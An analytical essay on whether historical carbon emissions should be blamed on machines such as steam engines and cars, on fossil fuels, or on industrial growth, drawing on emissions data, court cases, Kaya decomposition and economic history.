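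The network attributes the fall to the growth of solar and wind power and the conflict with Iran, and expects the drop in oil emissions to be short-lived. In Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), Zeke Hausfather and Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the budget, attribute the decline largely to oil and to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. The figures in Business Today's *Global fossil CO₂ emissions to fall in 2026* are consistent with this. Oil emissions are projected to fall from 12.84 to 12.59 billion tonnes, and that drop of 0.25 billion is larger than the fall in the total, about 0.15 billion.

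Clean energy still limited emissions. CSIRO's *Global carbon dioxide emissions*, a summary by Australia's national science agency, estimates that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes in 2026, or two thirds of what rising demand would otherwise have added. That leaves an increase of about 0.25 billion tonnes, so other causes had to remove about 0.4 billion to produce the fall. The oil shock probably accounted for most of that, and part came from a drop in American coal use, which had jumped in 2025 because of cold weather and expensive gas.

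Solar and wind support the fuel view directly, since people kept using more electricity while some of it stopped coming from coal and gas. Electric vehicles support it less well, because their buyers replaced the engine as well as the petrol. The oil shock cut emissions without anyone redesigning an engine, but partly by making people travel and ship less, which reduces $W$ and leaves $c$ unchanged. CSIRO notes that road emissions in India and Japan did not respond to the shock, because the governments there fix the price of road fuel, so drivers did not have to pay more.

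Glen Peters, one of the budget's researchers, says that "a drop in emissions in one year is not a peak" unless structural change causes it.

### From the fuels to the firms that sold them

People who blame fossil fuels usually go on to blame the producers, because producers can pay damages and change their behaviour and fuels can't. In *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to fossil fuel and cement producers* (2014), the American researcher Richard Heede used production records going back to 1854 to calculate the emissions attributable to each of 90 producers, seven of which made cement. For the fuel producers, he subtracted the fuel that ended up in products such as plastics and asphalt, then multiplied the remainder by the carbon content of each fuel. He then added emissions from gas flaring, methane leaks and the fuel that the producers burned themselves.

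The 90 producers accounted for 914 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and methane (with the methane converted to an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide), or 63% of the world's industrial emissions of the two gases from 1751 to 2010. Half of this total was emitted after 1985. Investor-owned companies such as Chevron and ExxonMobil accounted for about a third. The rest came from state-owned companies and from governments that ran their own mines and wells, as in the Soviet Union and China.

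InfluenceMap, a London think tank, now maintains Heede's data as the Carbon Majors database. Its 2024 edition traced 72% of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since the Industrial Revolution to 122 producers. The January 2026 update linked half of the world's fossil emissions in 2024 to 32 producers, down from 36 the year before.

Heede's attribution rule assigns fossil fuel producers all the emissions their customers release by burning their fuel. A litre of petrol counts in full against the oil company, and not at all against the driver or the car maker. A different rule could assign the same litre to the driver, and the accounts would still add up. The arithmetic therefore can't show that producers are to blame, though it can show that there are few enough of them to name. These producers are companies and states, so they wouldn't appear in a safety record of inventions.

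Courts have had to decide whether such a share creates legal responsibility. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, lives below a lake that has grown as a glacier melts, and fears that it will flood the town. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company, for about €17,000 towards the cost of protecting his house. He asked for 0.47% of the cost because that was RWE's share of historical industrial emissions in Heede's figures. He later reduced the share to 0.38%.

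The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed his claim against RWE on 28 May 2025. Its experts had put the chance of a flood reaching the house within thirty years at about 1%, which the judges considered too low to count as an imminent threat. But they agreed with him that German property law can oblige a large emitter to help prevent damage from climate change in proportion to its share of emissions, and held that the distance between Germany and Peru does not matter. They also rejected RWE's argument that it was only one emitter among millions. Because he lost on the facts, these findings do not bind other courts, though lawyers elsewhere can cite them.

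The lawsuit against RWE is of limited help in deciding whether to blame machines or fuels. Heede's figure counts the coal that the company dug, while the lawsuit concerned what came out of its chimneys. The judges did not have to choose between the two because RWE mines lignite, a soft brown coal, and burns it in its own power stations.

Courts have more difficulty holding a company responsible when it only sells fuel. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those of its customers, by 45% by 2030. The Court of Appeal in The Hague overturned that order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but doubted that selling less fuel would reduce its customers' emissions, since other companies could supply them instead. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The appeal judges'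 doubt is a problem for anyone who blames producers, because if other sellers would have stepped in, many of the emissions attributed to a producer might have happened anyway.

### Objections

Britain was already mining about three million tonnes of coal a year in 1700, before Newcomen built his engine, mostly to heat homes and supply trades such as brewing and salt-making. This partly answers an opponent who might say that coal lay harmlessly in the ground for 300 million years until machines created a use for it. The same objection also applies to engines, which do no harm without fuel. Lawyers use a but-for test, under which something causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. By that test, coal and the steam engine both caused the smoke of a Lancashire mill.

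This reply shows that fuel is as much a cause as the machine, but not that it is the only cause. To go further, the defender has to point out from the formula that changing the fuel can remove the emissions, while a better engine cannot. That is a good reason for governments to concentrate on fuels today. It is a weaker reason to clear engines of blame for the past, because they raised $W$ enormously, and three million tonnes a year would never have warmed the planet noticeably.

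Another objection is that steam engines helped to mine much of the coal as well as burning it. Before Newcomen's steam engine, miners drained their pits with sloping tunnels, horses and waterwheels, and seldom got much deeper than a hundred metres. By the 1840s the pit at Monkwearmouth in Sunderland was more than 450 metres deep. Some of the coal from such pits went to household grates and blast furnaces, so people who blame the machines could also blame them for part of the carbon from coal that no engine burned.

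Defenders can reply that the same engines drained the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, and nobody holds steam power responsible for what people later did with the copper. A pump makes a mineral available, and other people decide how to use it. But coal differed from copper because the engines also ran on it. Early engines wasted so much fuel that they were economical mainly at collieries, where they could burn small coal that nobody would buy. The engines needed cheap coal and the deep pits needed engines, so neither could have spread as it did without the other. The early tonnages are tiny compared with the total, but later fuel extraction also depended on machines. Edwin Drake used a steam engine to drill his Pennsylvania oil well in 1859, and the industry has used engines to drill and pump ever since. The objection seriously weakens the idea that the machines are neutral, and the reply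 answers only part of it.

The fuel account also leaves out deforestation and other changes in land use, the source of about a third of all the carbon dioxide that people have released. The Global Carbon Project expects land-use emissions to rise in 2026, mainly because of peat fires and forest damage in South-East Asia during an El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that brings drought to the region. Business Today puts the rise at about 0.7 billion tonnes, several times the fall in fossil emissions, so total carbon dioxide emissions are heading for a record of 43.3 billion tonnes.

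Someone who blames fossil fuels can concede that land clearing also contributed to climate change without weakening their case much, because fossil fuels can be to blame without being the only cause. The concession might count against the safety record of general-purpose technologies, though. An axe or a fire in the undergrowth isn't one, but farming might be, and farmers cleared most of the land. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar begin their list of such technologies with the domestication of plants, about ten thousand years ago.

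## The case for blaming industrial growth

People who blame industrial growth think emissions rose mainly because people made, moved, lit and heated more things every decade, and that different machines would have made little difference. People who blame the fuels take that amount of useful work as given. Factories ran on steam engines in 1880 and run on electric motors today, and petrol engines replaced horses on the roads in between, but emissions kept rising throughout. Our World in Data puts the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels at 6 billion tonnes in 1950 and over 20 billion in 1990, and this year's total is about 38 billion.

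Blaming industrial growth is most convenient for people who argue from past technologies that AI is safe, because it might leave general-purpose technologies with a clean safety record.

### The Kaya identity

The Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya gave economists the equation that they usually use to make this view precise. The Kaya identity writes emissions as a product of four factors:

$$E = P \times \frac{Y}{P} \times \frac{N}{Y} \times \frac{E}{N}$$

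Here $E$ is emissions, $P$ is population, $Y$ is world income (gross domestic product, or GDP) and $N$ is energy use. The factors are population, income per person, energy per dollar of income and emissions per unit of energy. The equation has to be true, because $P$, $Y$ and $N$ cancel and leave $E = E$. *Confronting the Kaya Identity with Investment and Capital Stocks* (Kemp-Benedict, 2012) relates it to an equation Ehrlich proposed in 1972, in which environmental impact equals population times affluence times technology.

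The table applies the identity to 1970 and 2023. The figures are rounded and use data from the World Bank, the Energy Institute and the yearly carbon budgets. Income is in 2015 dollars.

| Factor | 1970 | 2023 | Change | Part of the rise in emissions (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.7 billion | 8.1 billion | × 2.19 | +19 |
| Income per person | $5,100 | $11,400 | × 2.24 | +20 |
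| Energy per dollar | 10.8 MJ | 6.7 MJ | × 0.62 | −12 |
| CO₂ per megajoule | 73.1 g | 60.9 g | × 0.83 | −4 |
| CO₂ from fossil fuels and cement | 14.9 billion t | 37.7 billion t | × 2.53 | +23 |

The last column needs some explanation, because the four factors multiply and a rise in emissions has no obvious division among them. Suppose that population had changed first, with everything else still at its 1970 level. Emissions would have risen by 17.7 billion tonnes. If population had changed last, it would have added 20.5 billion. Logarithmic decomposition removes the dependence on order. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

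$$\ln 2.53 = \ln 2.19 + \ln 2.24 + \ln 0.62 + \ln 0.83$$

or, in numbers, 0.928 = 0.784 + 0.804 − 0.477 − 0.183. To turn these back into tonnes, one multiplies each term by the logarithmic mean of the two totals:

$$L = \frac{37.7 - 14.9}{\ln(37.7/14.9)} \approx 24.6 \text{ billion tonnes}$$

Income per person's share is 0.804 × 24.6, or about 20 billion tonnes. The four shares add up exactly to the rise.

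Growth in population and income, which together make up the growth of the world economy, added 39 billion tonnes to annual emissions. More efficient energy use and cleaner energy offset 16 billion of that. By this measure, growth accounts for more than the whole rise. Other statistics would change the split slightly. Measuring incomes by purchasing power, for example, would increase both the contribution from growth and the offset from efficiency, because poorer countries have grown faster and market exchange rates undervalue what they produce.

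The starting date matters more. Since 1850 the world economy has grown roughly eightyfold, according to historical estimates begun by the economist Angus Maddison, while fossil emissions have grown about 190-fold from 0.2 billion tonnes. Emissions per dollar more than doubled because coal and oil replaced firewood, animals and human muscle. Under the logarithmic method, growth still accounts for about five sixths of the increase in emissions, but the remaining sixth comes from the change in energy sources and doesn't support blaming growth.

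### From an identity to a cause

Emissions also equal the number of dentists in the world times emissions per dentist. This equation is as true as Kaya's, and because there are far more dentists than in 1970, the logarithmic method would attribute a large part of the rise in emissions to them. Nobody blames dentists, because nobody thinks that training fewer of them would have cut emissions by much. Income is a much more plausible cause, but the equation can't show that it is one. Anyone who says that growth caused the warming must also claim that, with less growth, energy per dollar and emissions per unit of energy would have been about the same.

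Kemp-Benedict gives a reason to doubt this. New equipment is usually cleaner, and it arrives through investment. He estimates that 58% of American emissions in 2005 came from operating capital such as power stations and industrial machinery, and that owners were retiring about 3.7% of it a year. If the economy grows by 3.1% a year, emissions per dollar from the old equipment fall at the sum of the two rates, 6.8% a year. Without growth, they fall at only 3.7%. Growth therefore raises one of Kaya's factors but also helps to lower another.

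Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements*, avoided the identity for a related reason. In their model, the economy turns income into emissions through four technologies that replace one another in turn: a pre-industrial one that emits no fossil carbon, one resembling coal, one resembling oil and gas, and a zero-carbon one. They fitted the model to long records of population, income and emissions, then measured which uncertainties mattered most for total emissions between 2018 and 2100. The date when the zero-carbon technology reaches half its full spread had the largest effect on its own. The productivity growth rate had no statistically significant effect on its own, but it explained a lot of the variation in combination with other variables.

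This is roughly what we would expect if growth multiplies the emissions of whatever technology people are using. The result doesn't transfer directly to the past, because people in the model's 2060 can choose solar power, an option a mill owner didn't have in 1850. But it does suggest that emissions are a product of growth and technology, so the question of which one to blame is badly posed.

Energy use may also drive growth. The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that land limited the English economy before coal, because people needed land for food, fodder and firewood, and that coal removed this limit. If he was right, growth was partly an effect of burning coal. Statistical tests of whether energy use drives income or income drives energy use have given conflicting results for different countries and periods.

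Economic shocks provide the best evidence that production causes emissions. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports that fossil emissions fell by 3.3% when the Soviet Union broke up, 1.5% in the financial crisis and 5.7% in the 2020 pandemic, and rose again each time. New machines do not explain these falls. The American sociologist Richard York compared countries between 1960 and 2008 and found that emissions per person rose by about 0.73% for each 1% of growth in income per person, but fell by only about 0.43% for each 1% of decline. He suggested that people keep using the cars, roads and buildings they acquired in better years.

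So if the machines stay the same, more production means more emissions, and I can't see how anyone would deny it.

 Over fifty years, though, owners replace nearly all their machines, and short-run shocks reveal little about what growth does then.

### Growing economies with falling emissions

Economists call it relative decoupling when emissions grow more slowly than the economy, and absolute decoupling when emissions fall while the economy grows. The world as a whole has achieved only relative decoupling. In 2025 energy-related emissions rose by about 0.4% while world GDP grew by about 3.1%, according to GreentechLead's *Global CO2 Emissions Reach 38.4 bn Tonnes in 2025 as Growth Slows*, which reports International Energy Agency figures. Emissions per dollar of GDP therefore fell by about 2.6%, but they needed to fall by 3% to keep total emissions level.

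*A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) covers research up to June 2019. It draws on 835 articles, selected from 11,609 references, and includes only studies of decoupling that had already happened. Relative decoupling was common for carbon dioxide and for materials. Long-term absolute decoupling was rare, though some industrialized countries had recently achieved it, more clearly for emissions within their borders than for emissions caused by their consumption.

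They looked at useful exergy, the useful work that the fuel argument takes as given. It is roughly the energy that ends up doing a job, such as turning a wheel or heating a furnace, after losses. Relative decoupling was uncommon for this measure. Countries have mostly got more income from each tonne of fuel by wasting less of it, while useful work has grown much more closely in step with the economy. This is good evidence for the growth view, because much of the decoupling so far has come from efficiency, which can't bring emissions to zero on its own.

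In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) applied a stricter test to 36 high-income countries. A country passed if its GDP rose every year from 2013 to 2019 while its emissions, smoothed over several years, kept falling. They used consumption-based emissions, which include emissions from producing a country's imports but not its exports, so that a country could not pass by moving its factories abroad. The eleven that passed were Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

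They then asked whether the eleven were cutting fast enough. They gave each country a share, proportional to its population, of the carbon dioxide that the world could still emit with a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. Emissions in the eleven were falling by 1.6% a year on average, and staying within those shares would have required cuts of 30% a year by 2025. At the pace they had achieved, the countries would need 223 years on average to cut emissions by 95%, and would emit 27 times their shares in that time.

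In the newest count, CSIRO reports that 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, compared with 22 in the previous decade. A year earlier, CSIRO (2025) counted 35. The 40 economies produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. From 2019 to 2025 the number rises to 59, but not all of those trends are statistically significant. CSIRO's count is larger than Vogel and Hickel's eleven, but the two aren't comparable, because CSIRO's covers the whole world and the carbon budget's standard figures count emissions within a country's borders.

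China, with 32% of fossil emissions, matters more than any of the 40. Its emissions may fall by 0.9% this year. *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) points out that Chinese manufacturers can add more value while the country's energy-intensive industries produce less. A car maker that moves to more expensive models raises GDP without necessarily using more steel. "The scale of production" can therefore mean physical output or its dollar value, and the growth view is more plausible if it means tonnes of steel and cement.

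### Green growth and degrowth

Supporters of green growth believe that countries can cut emissions enough without giving up economic growth. The OECD, the United Nations Environment Programme and the World Bank have promoted the idea. Supporters base their case partly on the trend in the counts above and partly on the spread of clean technology. Corinne Le Quéré, who led the Global Carbon Project's new analysis of clean technology, thinks that a further acceleration "could turn the tide on global emissions within a few years". Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that year and that power sector emissions fell by 0.9%.

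The American economist Robert Pollin argues that shrinking the economy is a weak way to cut emissions. If GDP fell by 10% and nothing else changed, emissions would fall by about 10%, but stopping the warming requires cutting them to nearly zero. Most of the cut has to come from cleaner energy either way, and that takes a great deal of investment. Kemp-Benedict's scenarios for the United States fit this argument fairly well. With growth of 3.1% a year, very clean new equipment and early retirement of the old, American emissions fall to 14% of their 1990 level by 2050. With no growth and 50% more capital per dollar of output, they fall to 6%. He concludes that deep cuts are compatible with growth in principle, but he doubts that the two will happen together, because no country has ever achieved both.

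Degrowth authors want rich countries to put cutting emissions and resource use ahead of raising GDP, and many want those countries to produce less overall. Vogel and Hickel accept that decoupling happens but argue that it is much too slow, and that growth makes cutting emissions harder because a larger economy needs more energy at any given level of technology. Haberl and colleagues also conclude that decoupling at the rates observed so far cannot deliver large, rapid cuts, and recommend adding limits on consumption and strictly enforced targets.

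Recent electricity statistics support the degrowth argument about demand. University of Sussex's *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains* reports that emissions from power generation kept rising after the 2015 Paris Agreement, despite rapid growth in wind and solar, because electricity demand grew faster. In the first three quarters of 2025, clean generation grew faster than demand for the first time. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* lists slower economic growth as one reason energy demand grew less last year.

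In Vogel and Hickel's figures for the United Kingdom, emissions per dollar of GDP fell by 5.3% a year and total emissions by 3.1%, which implies growth of about 2.3%. If the economy had not grown and emissions per dollar had still fallen as fast, total emissions would have dropped by 5.3% a year, so growth cancelled about two fifths of the possible cut. But the country needed cuts of 16% a year by 2025 to stay within its share, and ending growth would have closed only about a sixth of the gap. A degrowth author can reply that a planned reduction would target the most polluting production, such as flights and large cars, and so would cut emissions by more than GDP.

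Much of this dispute is about how fast rich countries can change in the next twenty years, which doesn't settle who or what to blame for the emissions of the last two hundred. Missing a 1.5°C target, for example, doesn't show that growth caused past emissions. Emissions have fallen in 40 countries while their economies grew, so growth need not raise emissions once people have alternatives to fossil fuels. For most of the period since 1850, people had few alternatives on the necessary scale, so growth explains past emissions better than it explains those of France or Sweden today.

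### Malm's *Fossil Capital*

The scholar Andreas Malm thinks that blaming "growth" is too vague. In *Fossil Capital* (2016), he blames a particular kind of growth, in which owners must keep expanding production to make a profit, and argues that they adopted steam power because it gave them more control over workers.

Malm's main evidence comes from the British cotton industry. Waterwheels supplied more than three times as much power as steam engines in Britain in 1800, and about the same amount in 1830. He argues that cotton masters switched to steam in the following decades, although water was still plentiful and usually cheaper, because steam let them build mills in towns. A mill beside a remote stream needed a village for its workers, and the owner could not easily replace them if they went on strike. In Manchester, plenty of people were looking for work.

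Water also ran low in dry weather. Owners had made up for lost days by working people longer when the river rose, but the Factory Acts of 1833 and 1847 restricted working hours and made this much harder. Reservoirs would have evened out the flow, but competing mill owners would have had to plan, pay for and share them, whereas each owner could buy coal independently. Malm extends the argument to recent decades, when companies moved production to China for cheap and disciplined labour. The factories there ran on coal power, and ships carried the goods back to customers in Europe and America.

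Critics reply that much of what Malm calls control was ordinary cost. Housing workers in the country was expensive, and towns offered merchants, mechanics and suppliers as well as labour. Nicholas Crafts and Nikolaus Wolf studied the 1838 locations of cotton mills and found that water power had helped to draw the industry to Lancashire, while existing investment in mills and the advantages of being near other firms kept it there after the change to steam. Steam didn't guarantee control either, since strikers shut mills across Lancashire in 1842 by knocking the plugs out of their boilers. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell has argued that coal strengthened workers, because miners and railwaymen could cut off a country's energy.

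The case also covers only the cotton industry, whose mills burned a small part of Britain's coal. Household fires and ironworks burned much more. The Soviet Union is another difficulty, because it had no private owners seeking profits and still built an economy that ran on coal, oil and gas. Malm accepts that Soviet emissions need a separate explanation, but answers that the Soviet economy is gone and emissions are still rising.

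The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty objects that a fairer world could have emitted more. If the same wealth had reached many more people in China and India earlier, more of them would have had electricity, fridges and cars. This is a good objection to blaming inequality for the warming, but a weaker one to Malm's account of how British factories came to depend on coal.

Malm's thesis is a problem for anyone who blames growth in general. If water could have driven the cotton mills for decades longer, industrial growth didn't require coal at that point, and the choice of machine made a difference. Owners were attracted by qualities of the steam engine itself, such as being able to put it anywhere and run it at any hour. Malm would blame the owners, but someone compiling a safety record could reasonably count his evidence against steam.

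### How growth leads back to the machines

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 paper on general-purpose technologies, whose title includes the phrase "engines of growth," such a technology raises output across the economy by prompting inventions in other industries. Economists therefore identify these technologies partly by the growth that follows from them. Someone who blames growth rather than steam for the warming has to explain what caused the growth, and steam is one of the standard answers.

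The Kaya identity hides this problem. A better engine lowers energy per dollar, so the decomposition counts it as cutting emissions. But the engine also makes goods and travel cheaper, so people buy more of them, and the extra emissions are counted under income per person rather than attributed to the engine. William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. In the table above, the same inventions could be responsible for both the 12 billion tonnes that efficiency saved and part of the 20 billion that income added.

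There are sensible ways to limit how much blame these technologies bear for growth. Population accounts for about half of the growth in the table, and although railways, fertilizer and electric pumps helped to keep more people alive, so did vaccines and soap. Education, trade and saving also raised incomes, and economic historians find that steam added little to British growth before about 1830. A rule against passing blame along a chain of causes, which courts usually follow when they hold a burglar responsible and not the locksmith who taught him, would limit the blame further, but it would also rule out credit for benefits. Anyone who credits electricity with a century of rising living standards can't consistently use that rule to excuse it from blame for emissions.

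Blaming growth excuses the technologies only to the extent that the growth would have happened without them. If steam engines, cars and power stations caused a third of it, they are responsible for roughly a third of its emissions, in addition to any already explained by their own use. If people would have expanded production nearly as fast in other ways, the technologies are responsible for much less, though those other ways might also have burned coal.

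## What would have been emitted without each technology

Applying the lawyers' but-for test here means estimating how fast production would have grown without steam engines, cars or power stations, and how much carbon dioxide people would then have released. People who blame the machines, people who blame the fuels and people who blame industrial growth first disagree over these estimates. They can accept the same figure for the coal that mill engines burned and still differ about what the mill owners would have done without engines.

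The emissions that a technology's absence would have avoided, $A$, have three parts:

$$A = T - S + G$$

$T$ is the technology's own emissions. $S$ is the emissions its substitutes would have produced doing the same work. $G$ is the extra emissions elsewhere in the economy that happened only because the technology made goods cheaper and people richer. Those who blame growth think $S$ is nearly as large as $T$, because owners would have found some other way to burn coal. Those who blame the machines think $S$ is small and $G$ is large. Those who blame the fuels think $S$ depends on what the substitutes would have run on.

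The answer also depends on what one removes. Gottlieb Daimler and Wilhelm Maybach independently built a petrol car in 1886, the year of Karl Benz's patent, so without Benz there would still have been cars at about the same time. To be useful, the test has to remove every machine of a type, whoever built it.

### British steam engines and their coal

The engineering historian John Kanefsky made the standard estimates of British steam power, which Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reproduces:

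| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 |

Steam engines burned little of Britain's coal in 1800. The Soft Machines blog post *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate, quoted by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, that they used a tenth of English output. The horsepower figures imply a similar share. Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and Watt's about 12.5. If the average engine burned 20 pounds per horsepower-hour and ran for 4,000 hours a year, together they burned about 1.25 million tons, or about 8% of British output.

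The share for 1870 is less certain. Crafts gives 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour for the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, but many owners still ran older ones. At 5 to 8 pounds and 3,500 hours a year, the engines in use burned 13 to 21 million tons of the roughly 100 million that Britain consumed. Locomotives and steamships burned a few million more. Most of the rest was burned for heat. Clark and Jacks (2004), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, put household use in England in the 1860s at about 22 million tons, and list ironworks, salt pans and brickworks among the industrial users.

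Even in 1913, Britain's colliery engines and railways burned 32.5 million tons of coal, slightly less than the 33.5 million that households used, according to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1925). Making pig iron used another 21.2 million. The 40% assumed earlier for steam's share of the world's emissions before 1900 therefore looks too high for Britain, though American railways may have raised the world figure. Lowering the assumed share to 25% would remove only about 7 billion tonnes from steam's total of 103 billion.

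### Could water have done the work?

In a 1978 book on steam power and industrialization, the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated what Britain would have lost without steam. He used a method called social saving, which multiplies the amount of work done by the extra cost per unit of doing it the next best way. He found that replacing every stationary steam engine in Britain in 1800 with water and wind power would have cost an estimated 0.2% of national income, or about six weeks of economic growth on Crafts's figures for the time.

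For emissions, this result mostly strengthens the case against steam, although people usually take it as a reason to play steam down. If water could have done the work of 1800 at so small a cost, then $S$ was close to zero, and the engines caused nearly all the carbon dioxide they emitted. The small social saving does reduce $G$, because an invention that added 0.2% to income can't have caused much burning elsewhere.

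Water became a less plausible substitute for steam as the century went on. Fouquet (2020), in *UK Historical Energy Dataset*, puts the capacity of British watermills at less than 0.2 gigawatts at its peak in 1870. Steam capacity by then was about 1.5 gigawatts on Kanefsky's figures, and by 1907 it was over 7. Britain's hydroelectric stations today total about 2 gigawatts, mostly in the Scottish Highlands, and they rely on dams and power lines that nobody could have built in 1870. So even if Malm is right that cotton mill owners in the 1830s had water to spare, by late in the century there was not nearly enough to replace steam.

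Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, argues that water and wind often could not replace steam even for small jobs. In 1858 the town of Bury St Edmunds asked about using river power to raise its water supply and was told this was "utterly impossible" because the river did not fall far enough. The steam engine it bought the next year had only about eight horsepower. London's four sewage pumping stations needed 2,528 horsepower. A better-than-average waterwheel supplied 40, so the city would have needed more than sixty wheels, on tributaries that may not have had a single suitable site.

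Bottomley also disputes Kanefsky's estimate of steam capacity, which relied partly on factory inspectors' returns to Parliament. Bottomley compiled his own list of engines in Suffolk and found nearly three times as much steam power in use in 1870 as the inspectors had recorded. Scaling up from there, he estimates that Britain had 3.3 million horsepower of steam capacity, 60% more than Kanefsky's figure. At the same rate of coal consumption as before, engines would have burned 19 to 30 million tons in 1870.

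Suffolk is a flat farming county, so it is a poor place for waterwheels and a risky basis for a national total. Bottomley chose it partly because its inspector was unusually diligent, so he expects the undercount elsewhere to be worse. His evidence is strong on sewage and water supply, where engineers of the time said what was possible, but much weaker on Lancashire and Yorkshire, which had hills, fast streams and most of the textile mills. It also doesn't show that steam was already important in the eighteenth century, since he could document only 16 engines in Suffolk as late as 1837.

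The disagreement makes little difference to estimates of steam's own emissions. If von Tunzelmann is right, waterwheels would have done the work without carbon, and if Bottomley is right, much of the work would not have been done. Either way, the engines' coal would have stayed in the ground unless somebody else had burned it. Clark and Jacks give a reason to doubt that others would have. Owners of coal land in north-east England charged rents of only about a tenth of the pithead price, and no owner of a shallow seam would have leased it so cheaply if he had expected the next seams to cost far more to dig. If extra coal cost little more to dig, lower demand from engines would hardly have reduced its price, so households would have had no reason to burn more. However, Clark and Jacks's series starts in the 1740s, when steam pumps were already draining pits, so we can't tell from it what coal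 would have cost without them.

### How much growth steam brought

The larger uncertainty is $G$, and Crafts's work is the most direct evidence on it. He used growth accounting, which splits growth in output per worker into the part due to each kind of equipment and the part due to using equipment better. Steam counts twice in this calculation, first through the growth in horsepower per worker, weighted by the share of national income that went to engine owners. From 1870 to 1910 that share was 2.2% and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, so this first contribution was 0.09% a year.

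The other entry is the fall in the cost of steam power. In constant prices, a year's use of one horsepower in a Lancashire mill cost £7.90 in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Multiplying the £3.90 saved by 9.659 million horsepower gives £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national income. Over the forty years, that is about 0.05% a year. Railways have separate entries, calculated in a similar way.

| Period | Stationary engines (% a year) | Railways | Total |
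|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts calls the contribution of stationary engines "always quite modest", and before 1830 it was tiny. But on his figures output per worker grew by only about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873, so steam, including railways, supplied about a third of that growth at its peak. Its contributions over 150 years add up to about 21%, so without them output per worker in 1910 would have been roughly a fifth lower. If people had burned proportionately less coal in hearths and furnaces, $G$ would have been about a fifth of that coal by 1910 and close to zero in 1830.

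That reading goes further than Crafts does. He says growth accounting doesn't answer the "much harder" question of how much a technology sped up growth, since without it people would have invested in something else. His table also measures the savings from each generation of engines against the one before it, not against waterwheels. His figures may understate steam's contribution, though, because they leave out gains that steam made possible in other industries, which he thinks were negligible before 1850 but may have mattered later. A fifth is a reasonable middle guess for Britain, but it may be too low for countries that industrialized along railways.

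Clark and Jacks apply the same test to coal by supposing that Europe had none. Heating English homes in the 1860s with English firewood would have taken about 25 million acres, nearly all the country's farmland. But forests around the Baltic and in Canada could have supplied the wood at about twice the price of coal. The extra cost would have been at most 2% of national income for households, and at least another 4% for industry if it had used as much energy as it did with coal. They suspect that ironworks would have moved abroad instead.

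Soft Machines objects that by the 1860s England was already rich, partly because of coal, and could afford firewood at prices it could not have paid in 1700. This is a good objection to their conclusion about growth, but coal is still a but-for cause of the emissions, because firewood from regrowing forests would have added little carbon dioxide in the long run.

### Cars, lorries and aircraft

Petrol engines had serious competitors at first. Of the roughly 4,200 cars American manufacturers built in 1900, about 1,700 ran on steam, 1,600 on batteries and only 900 on petrol. The Electric Vehicle Company ran hundreds of battery cabs in New York. The historian David Kirsch argues in *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* (2000) that electric fleets might have kept city work while petrol cars took the country roads.

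But neither rival would have saved much carbon at the time. Steam cars burned petrol or kerosene, usually more per mile than petrol cars did. Electric cars took their power mostly from coal-fired stations that turned about 5% of the heat into electricity and emitted nearly 7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. A light electric car that used 0.15 kilowatt-hours per kilometre therefore caused about 1 kilogram of emissions per kilometre, against roughly 0.3 for a Model T. Their emissions would have been equal by about the mid-1920s, when American stations reached 14% efficiency. In places with hydroelectric power, such as Norway or Buffalo, the electric car was far cleaner from the start.

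About 94% of the carbon dioxide attributed to combustion engines was emitted after 1950, so the early years matter mainly for what they made possible later. By 1950 an electric car would have been cleaner on most grids, but lead-acid batteries still limited it to short trips. A world without petrol cars would probably have had more trams, more trains and shorter journeys, though it is hard to say how much shorter.

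Some uses, such as flight, had no such alternative. A kilogram of petrol holds several hundred times as much energy as a kilogram of lead-acid battery, and even after engine losses it does about a hundred times as much work. William and George Besler flew a steam-powered biplane in California in 1933, but steam aircraft never entered airline service. Lorries had partial alternatives. Railways could take the long hauls, and electric vans and steam wagons made city deliveries, but none of these served farms and small towns well.

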